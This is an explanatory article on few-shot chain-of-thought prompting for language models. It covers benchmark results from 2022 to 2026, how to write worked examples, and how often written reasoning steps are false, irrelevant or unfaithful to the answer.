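# Few-shot prompting for multi-step reasoning in language models, and how often the written steps are irrelevant or invented

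## What few-shot prompting with written steps is

Few-shot prompting gets a large language model to perform a task by placing a few solved examples in its input, before the new case. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. If the examples show the working as well as the answer, the model usually writes out its own working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and reported that it raised the scores of the largest models of the day on arithmetic and several kinds of commonsense question.

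The written steps may include statements that are false, or true but irrelevant, and the final answer can still be right. What the model does with its input text helps explain how this can happen.

### One token at a time

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. To get an answer out of the model, software picks a token by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, over and over, until a token comes up that marks the end. (Wei and colleagues had the software take the most probable token every time, a rule with the name "greedy decoding".)

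The prompt is the text that a user supplies. Here is a complete prompt, with its parts separated to make it easier to read. The pear example comes from Wei and colleagues, and the candle question was added for illustration.

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Worked example: question | Yes or no: Would a pear sink in water? |
| Worked example: first step | The density of a pear is about 0.6 g/cm³, which is less than water. |
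| Worked example: second step | Thus, a pear would float. |
| Worked example: answer | So the answer is no. |
| New question | Yes or no: Would a candle sink in water? |
| Blank | The model continues from this point. |

A worked example is one solved question in the prompt, with its steps and answer; papers also call it an exemplar or demonstration. A step is one sentence or claim in a chain of thought, the unit that researchers label and count. Real prompts contain several worked examples. Wei and colleagues wrote eight for most of their arithmetic tests.

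The model processes all of this as a single run of text. Training adjusted its weights to predict all kinds of text, and in ordinary text a pattern that has just occurred tends to occur again. The model is therefore much more likely to follow the density, comparison and verdict about a pear with another density, comparison and verdict than with a bare yes or no. It would likely give the density of wax as about 0.9 g/cm³, state that this is less than that of water, and end with the same closing phrase as the pear example. That phrase is useful because a scoring program can search for it and read off the answer.

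Zero-shot prompting leaves out the solved examples and simply asks the question, with or without an instruction to reason step by step.

### Why the order matters

A model that answers at once draws its answer *a* from p(*a* | *q*), the probability of each answer given the whole prompt *q*. A model that writes steps *z* before answering draws the answer from p(*a* | *q*, *z*), because the steps are then part of its input. If the model answers first and writes the steps afterwards, it draws the answer from p(*a* | *q*) and the steps from p(*z* | *q*, *a*), so the steps cannot have changed the answer. If that answer is wrong, the model is continuing a text that already contains a wrong answer, and the most probable continuation may well be a justification of it.

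(This applies to steps that the model itself writes after its answer. Explanations that follow the answers inside the worked examples still come before the new question, and so they can affect it.)

The undated blog post *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3* gives an early measurement of the effect. Its author gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, four products, each with a verdict on whether it was a good thing to sell to startups, and then a fifth product, a suite of legal compliance tools, to judge. GPT-3 assigned a probability of 53% to yes and 42% to no. When the author added a line of reasoning before each of the four verdicts, GPT-3 generated a reason, that startups are small and have no legal department, and then assigned 88% to no and 10% to yes.

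That is a large swing, but it can't all be attributed to the reason GPT-3 generated, because the four examples had also changed. The author also preferred "no" only as a matter of personal opinion, and a company without lawyers might want compliance software more than most.

Wei and colleagues tested the order more systematically by prompting two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM, with worked examples in which the chain came after the answer. On arithmetic problems, the models did about as well as they did with no chain at all. In another variant, the models wrote a row of dots the same length as the equation the problem called for, and then the answer. Their scores were again about the same as with no chain, so extra tokens without content did not help these models. Both results concern arithmetic, where a later sum often needs the result of an earlier one.

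*NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, suggests, as speculation, that models such as GPT-3 need to write down their steps because they have no recurrent state, meaning no separate memory that they update as they go, so they have to reuse their own output as working memory. The page also gives a toy calculation in which each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *P*, so the whole chain succeeds with probability *P*ⁿ. Splitting a problem into easier steps raises *P*, and small rises in *P* matter a lot. A chain of five steps succeeds about 59% of the time if each step succeeds 90% of the time, and about 95% of the time if each succeeds 99% of the time.

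The calculation assumes that one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. That is reasonable for long multiplication, but it often isn't for yes-or-no questions, as in the pear example.

### The pear does not weigh that little

The first step of the pear example is false. Ghonimy, Alayouni and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Physical–Mechanical Characterization of Fruits for Enhancing Post-Harvest Quality and Handling Efficiency*, measured Le Conte pears from an Egyptian orchard. The average fruit had a mass of 173.3 g and displaced 175.2 cm³ of water, giving a density of 0.99 g/cm³, compared with about 1.00 for fresh water. Ozturk, Ercisli and colleagues (2009), in *Some chemical and physico-mechanical properties of pear cultivars*, measured 1.00 for the Santa Maria variety and 1.09 for Deveci. So a Le Conte pear barely floats, a Santa Maria could float or sink, and a Deveci sinks.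 Fruit packers who move produce through water tanks deal with this routinely, and can dissolve salts in the water to float produce that would otherwise sink, as Negrete explains in *Flotation Aids*.

None of these fruits has a density near 0.6. Ghonimy and colleagues did measure 0.6 as the *bulk* density of pears, which is the mass of a heap of fruit divided by the volume of the heap, including the air gaps. The figure in the prompt may come from there, or the match may be chance.

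The demonstration contains a false fact, a valid inference from it (an object with a density of 0.6 does float), and an answer that is true only of some pears. Wei and colleagues took the question from an existing set and wrote the chain by hand, so no model made the mistake.

Counting bad steps requires labels for them, which the pear example can illustrate. An invented step states as fact something that is false or that the given text contradicts, such as the pear's density of 0.6 g/cm³. The label implies nothing about intent. A step is unsupported if a checker has looked for a source and found none, though the claim may still be true. An irrelevant step, such as "Pears grow on trees," does not help to answer the question, whether or not it is true. An invalid inference is a step that does not follow from the steps before it, even if they are all true, as in "A pear has a density of 0.99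 g/cm³, so it sinks." People can apply these labels by reading the steps, or they can use a verifier, a program or model that judges whether a step or a whole chain is correct.

### The questions researchers ask

How much a model can invent in its written steps depends a lot on the question. GSM8K is a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, such as how many tennis balls Roger has after buying two more cans. Each problem states most of the information needed to solve it, and the answer is a number, so wrong steps will rarely produce it by chance.

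The commonsense sets differ in that the model has to supply facts from outside the question. CommonsenseQA is multiple choice. One question asks where Sammy should go if he wants to be where the people are, and the right option out of five is "populated areas". The chain that Wei and colleagues wrote for it rules out race tracks because they don't have a lot of people, though races often draw crowds. StrategyQA, the source of the pear question, has yes-or-no questions that take several facts to settle, and the solver has to work out which facts are needed. Sports Understanding, part of a large collection of tests called BIG-bench, asks whether a sentence is plausible. In one example, João Moutinho catches a screen pass in the NFC championship. The answer is no, because he plays soccer and the championship belongs to American football. With only two possible answers, a nonsensical chain will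 still reach the right one about half the time.

HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset, contains questions whose answers draw on more than one Wikipedia article. It includes the passages and marks the sentences that support each answer, so a checker can compare a model's steps with the source text. This is much harder to do for commonsense questions.

Trick questions appear in all of these. A trick question has a false premise, a distracting detail or a changed version of a familiar puzzle that suggests an obvious but wrong answer. For example, "Which is heavier, a kilogram of steel or two kilograms of feathers?" is so similar to the old riddle that "they weigh the same" comes to mind at once.

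### From a text adventure to reasoning models

Hobbyists were the first to discover that writing out steps could help a language model solve problems. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, the discovery came in July 2020, when people with early access to GPT-3, some through the text-adventure game AI Dungeon 2, noticed that the model failed at most simple multiplication. They found that they could get it to solve these problems by setting up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through them step by step. The forum post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* records one of these early experiments.

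Academic groups came to the idea separately. Nye and colleagues published their work on "scratchpads" in 2021. According to Wei and colleagues' summary, a model was better at predicting the output of a Python program when it first predicted the intermediate results line by line. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that a few worked examples in plain language could get a model to write out steps on many kinds of problem, without any training.

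In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were optional. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. The model then wrote out steps but did not end with fixed wording for the answer, so they ran it a second time. The second prompt consisted of the question, the steps the model had just generated, and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". This procedure makes the mechanism unusually easy to see, since the model's own steps become part of the next prompt. It also makes scoring a little rough. For example, if the model replied "probably 375 and 376", the software recorded 375.

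*NN Inner Monologue* notes that by 2023 developers were routinely training models on chains of thought generated by models. Reasoning models, which followed, are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning (which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score). They do this without a worked example or instruction.

### Three questions to keep apart

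Wei and colleagues called a chain of thought a window into the model's behaviour that suggests how the model *might* have reached an answer. They added that fully explaining the computation behind an answer was still an open problem, and warned that nothing guarantees correct reasoning. Whether the answer is right, whether the steps are right, and whether the steps produced the answer are three separate questions.

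In an invented example, a model is asked, "Yes or no: Is a whale unable to breathe under water?" The correct answer is yes. The model writes, "Whales are mammals. Mammals breathe air with lungs. So a whale cannot breathe under water. The answer is yes." The answer is correct, and the steps are true and support it. In this example, the model also used those steps to reach its answer.

The final answer can be wrong even when every step is true and follows from the ones before it. For example, the model might write the same three steps but end with "The answer is no" because the word "cannot" in the last step made "no" more probable. The steps still produced the answer in this case.

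The written steps can also be wrong when the final answer is right. For example, the model writes "A whale is a kind of seal. Seals breathe air with lungs. So a whale cannot breathe under water", and correctly answers yes. Whales are not seals, but the false step leads to the right answer, just as the density of 0.6 leads to the conclusion that a pear floats.

The remaining failure is harder to spot. The model writes the good chain word for word and gives the right answer, but it would have said yes whatever the steps had been, perhaps because the question and its answer occurred together many times in its training text. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, so this one is unfaithful even though every step is correct. Its text is identical to that of a faithful chain, so detecting the failure requires changing the steps, or probing the model's computation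 in some other way, to see whether the answer depends on them.

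## When written steps and worked examples improve the answer

Someone writing a prompt has to decide whether to ask for steps and whether to supply worked examples. An example that includes steps also prompts the model to write its own, so separating the two effects requires comparing four prompts: the question alone, the question with an instruction to reason step by step, solved examples that give only answers, and solved examples that also give steps.

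### The commonsense results of 2022

Wei and colleagues compared examples that gave only answers with examples that also gave steps, so the steps account for any difference in scores. When the examples included steps, their largest model, a version of PaLM with 540 billion parameters, scored 75.6% on StrategyQA, against 69.4% for the best earlier system. It scored 95.4% on Sports Understanding, against 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast.

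The paper's text gives 75.6% for StrategyQA, but its full table of results gives 77.8%. The more useful comparison is with the same model without steps, which scored 68.6% on StrategyQA and 80.5% on Sports Understanding. On CommonsenseQA, the steps raised PaLM's score only slightly, from 78.1% to 79.9%.

Other models did worse with written steps on some datasets. GPT-3's score fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on CommonsenseQA, and that of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, fell from 82.3% to 77.9%. But Codex's score rose from 71.7% to 98.5% on Sports Understanding.

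The form of the questions probably explains much of this. The João Moutinho example reduces a vague question about plausibility to identifying his sport and the championship's sport, then comparing them. The same steps usually work for a new sentence about another athlete, but no single set of steps covers the questions in CommonsenseQA.

The order of steps and answer matters on Sports Understanding, as it did in arithmetic. The largest LaMDA model scored 59.5% without steps, 63.0% with steps after the answer and 85.8% with steps before it.

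### Separating the steps from the examples

Kojima and colleagues tested prompts without examples on text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues also used. The table combines results from the two papers to cover all four prompts, and gives the percentage of correct answers. Kojima and colleagues measured everything in the two arithmetic rows, GSM8K and the easier MultiArith. In the commonsense rows, the two columns with examples come from Wei and colleagues.

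| Question set | Bare question | Instruction to reason step by step | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 22.7 | 79.3 | 33.8 | 93.0 |
| GSM8K | 12.5 | 40.5 | 15.6 | 48.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 64.0 | 79.5 | 73.5 |
| StrategyQA | 54.3 | 52.3 | 65.9 | 65.4 |

On arithmetic, most of the gain came from the written steps, and worked examples added another 8 to 14 points. On the commonsense sets, the examples added 7 to 13 points, but the steps reduced that gain. The losses on CommonsenseQA are harder to dismiss than those on StrategyQA, which are too small to mean much because the two groups' scores for the same GSM8K prompt differ by almost two points.

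The StrategyQA row also depends on the closing phrase used in scoring. Kojima and colleagues' main results used a phrase tailored to each type of question, and with it the StrategyQA score rose from 12.7% to 54.8% when the model wrote steps. The first score is far below chance, probably because the software often failed to find a usable yes or no in the output. With the plain phrase "The answer is", which the table uses throughout, the gain disappeared. Writing steps lowered the CommonsenseQA score with both phrases (from 68.8% to 64.6% with the tailored one).

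One published CommonsenseQA failure shows how written steps can make an answer worse. The question asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be found. The model wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, so it answered "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered without written steps. There is little wrong with the reasoning, but the task was to choose the most fitting option, and the model reached that option in its first step and then continued to a broader one.

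Unsuitable examples can be worse than none. When Kojima and colleagues put CommonsenseQA examples before MultiArith problems, GPT-3 solved 27.0% of the problems, compared with 78.7% when it was given the instruction alone.

### How large the model has to be

In 2022, the benefit of written steps depended heavily on model size. Wei and colleagues found that steps lowered the scores of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and that clear gains generally appeared only at around 100 billion. On StrategyQA, adding steps lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 55.6% to 53.5%, but raised that of the 62-billion version from 58.4% to 63.4% and that of the largest from 68.6% to 77.8%.

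Some of the harm to small models had little to do with reasoning. The smallest LaMDA fell from 46.4% to 24.9% on StrategyQA, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion, so there was no answer to score.

In a large exception to the size rule, written steps raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score on Sports Understanding from 55.1% to 75.2%. Perhaps a small model can benefit from steps if each one is easy enough.

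The model size at which written steps begin to help has since fallen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, attributes this to better methods and to training models specifically on chains of thought. Developers can also teach step-by-step reasoning to a much smaller model by distillation, which means training it on a large model's output.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models with and without written steps. On mathematical questions, written steps raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, from 16.0% to 47.8%. Llama 2 7B, a model of nearly the same size released a year earlier, gained much less, rising from 9.3% to 17.2%.

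### Why arithmetic gains more than recall

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences to find which questions benefit from written steps. In the 110 papers that compared writing steps with answering directly, the average gain from steps was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (tasks a program could carry out, such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

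Their own experiments showed the same pattern. Averaged over the 14 models, written steps raised accuracy from 22.6% to 50.2% on mathematics, but only from 74.8% to 75.7% on commonsense questions. On CommonsenseQA, nine of the models did worse with steps. On StrategyQA, ten models improved consistently, which makes sense because its questions take several facts to answer. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, rose from 65.0% to 73.4%, though GPT-4o fell from 85.5% to 84.5%.

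On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from written steps came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

To explain the pattern, Sprague and colleagues divided problem-solving into planning and execution. In one of their problems, Courtney says that there were 48 people, and Kelly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20%. Planning means recognising that 48 is 1.2 times the true number, and execution means dividing 48 by 1.2 to get 40.

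Models wrote the plan as a short Python program and then finished the problem in one of three ways. They gave the answer straight after the program, worked through the program step by step, or had a Python interpreter run it. On many of the question sets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Working through the plan in writing brought strong performance, and using the interpreter usually did better still.

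So on arithmetic, the steps mainly record intermediate results. Commonsense questions often have no intermediate results to record. For example, Sprague and colleagues quote a CommonsenseQA question that asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. You have to think of a waterfall, but there is nothing to calculate.

The boundary between symbolic and other questions is somewhat loose, though. Sprague and colleagues call a question symbolic if it has a natural and widely agreed translation into a formal system. They put MuSR, a set of long story puzzles, under "soft reasoning", yet written steps raised GPT-4o's score from 45.3% to 67.6% on the MuSR puzzles about where people will look for objects. They describe MuSR as partly symbolic, which is fair, but a category is hard to refute if it can be widened afterwards to include exceptions. It may be safer to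 say that steps help when the answer depends on intermediate results that are hard to keep track of, such as who saw which object move.

Writing steps takes more computation than answering directly, and Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount. A one-point gain might disappear in such a comparison.

### Tests since 2024

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested default reasoning, which is close to common sense and draws conclusions from generics unless something overrides them. A generic is a statement such as "birds fly", which people accept even though penguins don't. Among models that scored above 75% when they answered directly, asking for steps lowered accuracy by 11.14% on average.

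That average needs some caution because results varied widely from model to model (the standard deviation was 15.74%), and models chosen for their high scores have more room to fall than to rise. Weak models could gain a lot, as when one version of Code Llama went from 6.48% to more than 62%. Still, the losses among strong models fit Sprague and colleagues' conclusion that written steps help little outside calculation and formal logic.

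In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested models on 198 difficult science questions and ran each condition 25 times. Telling models without special reasoning training to think step by step modestly improved their average performance but made their answers more variable. A user who asks once may therefore get a worse answer even if the average has improved.

By 2025 many chat models wrote steps without being asked. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* reports in its summary that an instruction to write steps was more useful for models that did not already do so. A small gain from the instruction is therefore weak evidence about the value of steps, because the model may have written them both with and without it.

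### What examples add to newer models

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, asked for written steps in every prompt and varied only the examples. They mainly tested Qwen2.5 (Alibaba), Llama 3 (Meta), Gemma 2 (Google) and Ministral-8B (Mistral), with models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and 5,000 competition problems from MATH, a harder set.

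The apparent benefit of the examples on GSM8K came from a scoring error. The prompt told the model to put its final answer inside the typesetting command \boxed{}, but the scoring software, OpenCompass, took the last number in the output. If a model wrote "She earns \boxed{18} dollars from 9 eggs", the software would record 9 and mark a correct answer wrong. The worked examples ended with the answer, so models that copied their format lost fewer points.

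Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the number in the box, and the prompt without examples then beat all the others in that comparison. They also tried several published methods for choosing eight examples from the training problems. For strong models, the results were about the same as with no examples, or worse. When examples helped, the gain was often only about 0.2%. Examples written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, did somewhat better than the traditional ones but gave little or no improvement over using none.

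Cheng and colleagues conclude that examples mainly teach strong models the output format, and that these models tend to ignore their content. "Ignore" may be too strong. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 91 problems wrong both with and without examples, 92 wrong only without examples, and 91 wrong only with eight examples. The examples evidently changed many of its answers but barely changed its total number of errors.

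Examples still helped weaker models after the correction. They significantly raised accuracy for Llama 3.2 1B and for two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples, though it is less than a quarter the size of the two older models. By 2025, then, a model's training predicted whether it needed examples better than its size did.

All of these results are in mathematics, and strong models were trained on a great deal of worked mathematics. Examples can have different effects on less familiar tasks. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested models on images from materials science. Giving GPT-4o 16 solved examples raised its score on one group of questions from 52.17% to 73.52%, but examples notably lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score. In the generics test, examples raised Claude 3 Haiku's score by 25.08% and lowered that of the much stronger Claude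 3 Opus by 6.81%.

The best evidence on the ordinary commonsense datasets again comes from Sprague and colleagues, who ran a version of their experiment with seven examples for CommonsenseQA and six for StrategyQA. Adding examples made little difference to which datasets benefited from written steps.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models already think step by step without being told to. Meincke and colleagues found that adding the instruction brought these models only marginal gains and made them take 20% to 80% longer. *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026*, from the newsletter acdigest (2026), puts these gains at 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for its o4-mini.

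Worked examples can lower reasoning models' scores. DeepSeek found that examples with written steps hurt its reasoning models and left them out of its own evaluations, according to tianpan.co's *Prompting Reasoning Models Differently* (2026). *Absurd World* (2026) tested models on questions set in worlds with altered rules. A 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 answered all of them correctly without examples, so examples could not have raised its score. With examples, it answered between 88% and 98% correctly, depending on the rule. Examples also lowered the score of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, from 89% to 67% under one of the rules, while Qwen2.5 72B stayed close to perfect.

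OpenAI has given similar advice since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. According to the original documentation, quoted in VentureBeat's *How to prompt on OpenAI o1*, instructing the model and giving examples "may not enhance performance and can sometimes hinder it". The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI later advised avoiding the phrase "think step by step" and starting without examples.

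OpenAI still suggests adding a few examples when the output has to meet complicated requirements, and making sure they match the instructions closely. The software developer Simon Willison, who quotes this passage, was surprised because he considered examples the most powerful prompting technique he knew.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* guide, written for a newer model, recommends describing the desired outcome and avoiding step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". This advice applies to steps that the user dictates, and a user can still ask the model to explain its answer.

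### Choosing a prompt

For a model without special reasoning training, it makes sense to ask for steps when a question involves calculation or tracking several things at once. If the question calls for a single fact, it makes sense to ask for a direct answer first. Examples are worth trying when the task is unfamiliar or the answer needs a particular format. With a reasoning model, it makes sense to start with just the question, without examples or a request for steps.

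In the table's 2022 rows, the scores without steps come from prompts whose examples give only answers. A dash means none of these works made the comparison.

| Model | Questions | No steps | Steps without examples | Steps with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 2022 | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Wei and colleagues: 4.9%, PaLM 8B | Kojima and colleagues: not effective | Wei and colleagues: 4.1% |
| Small, 2022 | Commonsense (StrategyQA) | Wei and colleagues: 55.6%, PaLM 8B | — | Wei and colleagues: 53.5% |
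| Large, 2022 | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Wei and colleagues: 17.9%, PaLM 540B | Kojima and colleagues: 43.0% | Wei and colleagues: 56.9% |
| Large, 2022 | Commonsense (StrategyQA) | Wei and colleagues: 68.6%, PaLM 540B; 65.9%, GPT-3 | Kojima and colleagues: 52.3%, GPT-3 | Wei and colleagues: 77.8%, PaLM 540B; 65.4%, GPT-3 |
| Recent, without reasoning training | Mathematics | Sprague and colleagues: 22.6% | Sprague and colleagues: 50.2% | Cheng and colleagues: better than steps alone only for weaker models |
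| Recent, without reasoning training | Commonsense | Sprague and colleagues: 74.8% | Sprague and colleagues: 75.7% | Sprague and colleagues: similar to steps alone |
| Reasoning | Difficult science | Does not arise | Meincke and colleagues: marginal gain from the instruction | — |
| Reasoning | Altered worlds | Does not arise | *Absurd World*: 100%, DeepSeek-R1 | *Absurd World*: 88–98% with solved examples |
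| Reasoning | CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA | Does not arise | — | — |

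## Writing the worked examples

Anyone writing worked examples for a prompt must choose the questions, write out the steps and decide how each example ends. Wei and colleagues tested many of these choices one at a time on the largest LaMDA model, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers. MAWPS is a collection of arithmetic problems, mostly easier than those in GSM8K. Date Understanding asks for a date that follows from a short description. The coin questions ask whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. A dash marks a test they did not report.

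| What the worked examples contained | GSM8K | MAWPS | Date Understanding | Sports Understanding | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 21.5 | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Steps, then answer (writer A) | 14.3 | 57.9 | 26.8 | 85.8 | 99.6 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | — | — | — |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 21.3 | 61.6 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 | 20.9 | 63.0 | 50.2 |
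| Steps by writer B | 15.5 | 58.2 | 27.4 | 75.4 | 77.5 |
| Steps by writer C | 17.6 | 60.1 | 25.5 | 81.1 | 71.4 |
| Shorter steps by writer A | 11.1 | 59.6 | — | — | — |
| Three sets of examples from GSM8K | 12.6–12.7 | 53.9–60.9 | — | — | — |

### Which questions, and how many

For CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, Wei and colleagues picked training questions at random and wrote steps for them. In arithmetic, the exact choice of examples made little difference. The examples in the last row of the table are random GSM8K training problems with solutions written by crowd workers, and their GSM8K scores are less than two points below those for writer A's examples.

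Those problems took at most two steps to solve. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-step Reasoning*, instead picked the training problems whose solutions had the most steps. Their GSM8K examples averaged 9.0 steps (they counted each line as a step), compared with 3.4 in the examples by Wei and colleagues. GPT-3's score on GSM8K rose from 48.1% to 55.4%, and Codex's from 61.0% to 66.6%.

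Not all of the reported gains come from the extra steps. On MathQA, another set of maths problems, Codex gained 18 points with long examples, from 29.3% to 47.3%. But random examples from MathQA's training data brought it to 40.5%, so more than half of the gain probably came from showing the model the right kind of problem. On MultiArith, Codex did slightly better with random examples (97.3%) than with long ones (95.8%).

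StrategyQA has no ready-made chains of this kind, so Fu and colleagues picked its longest questions and wrote the steps themselves. Their method matched the best earlier result on StrategyQA. However, length is a rough guide to the complexity of commonsense questions. "Would a sophist use an épée?" is only six words, but answering it requires knowing when sophists lived and when people began to use the épée.

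Wei and colleagues stopped at eight examples because the model's input could hold only 1,024 tokens. They used seven for CommonsenseQA and six for StrategyQA. Written steps generally still helped with other numbers of examples. Fu and colleagues compared 24 examples of three steps each with eight examples of nine steps each, so both prompts had 72 steps. They concluded that the number of steps per example mattered most, so for multi-step problems it makes sense to look for harder examples before adding more of them.

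They also favored longer chains in the model's output. They generated 50 chains for each question and took the most common answer among the longest 30 to 40. GPT-3 scored 72.6% on GSM8K this way, compared with 71.5% when they counted the answers from all 50 chains.

### How much to write in each step

Examples that gave only an equation before the answer helped LaMDA on MAWPS but not on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points in his first 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the next 20. After equation-only examples, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6. The equation takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points, and the sum is also wrong. It should be 9, which happens to be the right answer to the problem. After examples with full steps, LaMDA first worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second period, then added them to the 4.

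Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023), in *What makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, found the same with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The model solved 10.01% of GSM8K problems when the steps in its examples were bare equations, 10.11% when the examples had no steps, and 27.37% when they had full steps.

The wording can still be brief. With Writer A's shorter steps, LaMDA scored three points lower on GSM8K but nearly two points higher on MAWPS. For Sports Understanding, Madaan and colleagues cut two sentences about the basketball player Jamal Murray down to "Jamal Murray → basketball. perfect from the line → basketball". This raised PaLM's score by 1% and GPT-3's by 16.6%, relative to their scores with full sentences.

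This is compatible with the advice to use examples with many steps, because the arrows shorten the wording but keep both facts. When Madaan and colleagues also removed the facts, leaving only a statement that the player and the action belong to the same sport, PaLM's score fell from 93.67% to 74.13%.

### Steps before the answer

Putting the steps first made an even bigger difference on the coin questions than on Sports Understanding. LaMDA was almost always right when it wrote the steps before the answer, and no better than chance when it wrote them afterwards. Wei and colleagues included the answer-first test to see whether the examples helped merely by getting the model to use relevant knowledge, which they could do with the steps in either position. Most of the gain disappeared when the steps came last, so this effect can explain only a little of it.

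Order can matter within a sentence too. Madaan and colleagues rewrote the steps in the word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character, as in "A basketball player, Jamal Murray is." PaLM's score on Sports Understanding dropped to 68.26%, below the 71.08% it reached with no steps. They suggest the model had to name the sport at the start of the sentence, which is close to answering before reasoning. In the normal order, the athlete's name comes first and makes the right sport more probable.

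### Writer, order and answer format

Writers A, B and C were co-authors of the paper by Wei and colleagues, and were told only to write down the reasoning that led to the answer. Prompts with any one writer's steps scored higher than prompts without steps on every dataset tested, but scores differed between writers by up to 28 points on the coin questions. In a preliminary test, two co-authors failed to write examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote a prompt with which the model did the task perfectly.

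Rearranging the examples usually had little effect. Over five random orders, the standard deviation was 0.4 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on Sports Understanding, but 11.1 on the coin questions with writer C's steps. Wei and colleagues suspect that several examples in a row with the same answer push the model towards that answer. They cite an earlier experiment in which reordering examples changed GPT-3's accuracy on a two-way classification task from 54.3% to 93.4%. Their own coin prompt, as printed, has four examples in a row that end in "no". Prompts for yes-or-no questions can easily include equal numbers of each answer in mixed order.

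Every example should also end with the same phrase, and its steps should follow the same pattern. When Madaan and colleagues varied the sentence structure across the sports examples, PaLM's score fell from 93.67% to 79.01%. The model still wrote useful facts, such as that Nick Foles is a football player and that the puck belongs to ice hockey, but it failed to reach the right answer from them.

### Examples with wrong steps

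The examples that Wei and colleagues published contain other mistakes besides the pear's density. In one CommonsenseQA example, the question is what a fox was looking for when it walked from the city into the forest. The steps lead to "natural habitat", which is option (c) in the printed prompt, but the example ends with "(b)", the hen house. According to the steps, nothing else on the list is in the forest, although the list includes pretty flowers.

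In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested how much such errors matter by writing bad examples. They took eight arithmetic examples, kept the opening statements, which repeat facts from the question, and rewrote the rest so that it no longer led logically to the answer. One example asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42, and they eat 35.

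| Part | Valid example | Invalid example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the question | Originally, Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42. | Originally, Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42. |
| First calculation | So in total they had 32 + 42 = 74. | So her sister had 42 - 32 = 10 chocolates more than Leah has. |
| Second calculation | After eating 35, they had 74 - 35 = 39 pieces left in total. | After eating 35, since 10 + 35 = 45, … |
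| Third calculation | None | … they had 45 - 6 = 39 pieces left in total. |
| Answer | The answer is 39. | The answer is 39. |

The invalid version starts with a comparison that is true but useless. It then adds the 35 chocolates that the sisters ate, and subtracts a 6 that appears nowhere in the question. (Another of the invalid examples doesn't even reach the right answer: it leaves Michael with 37 golf balls instead of 33.)

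Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 800 GSM8K problems. It solved 48.5% with the valid examples and 39.5% with the invalid ones. They also tested it on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts, such as how the founder of the fashion line Versus died. The Bamboogle score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 45.2 with the valid examples and 39.4 with the invalid ones.

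With invalid examples, GPT-3 kept 81% of its score on one dataset and 87% on the other, consistent with the paper's claim that such examples preserve 80 to 90% of the performance. These percentages overstate the benefit of the invalid examples a little, because GPT-3 scored 15.4% on GSM8K and 20.6 on Bamboogle with no steps. The invalid examples kept about three quarters of the gain from adding steps.

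That is still a lot, and when the model's answer was right, the steps that led to it were almost always valid. Wang and colleagues print what GPT-3 wrote for one question after the invalid examples. In the question, Julie has a 120-page book, read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and wants to read half of the rest tomorrow. GPT-3 correctly worked out 24 pages for today, 36 in total, 84 remaining and 42 for tomorrow.

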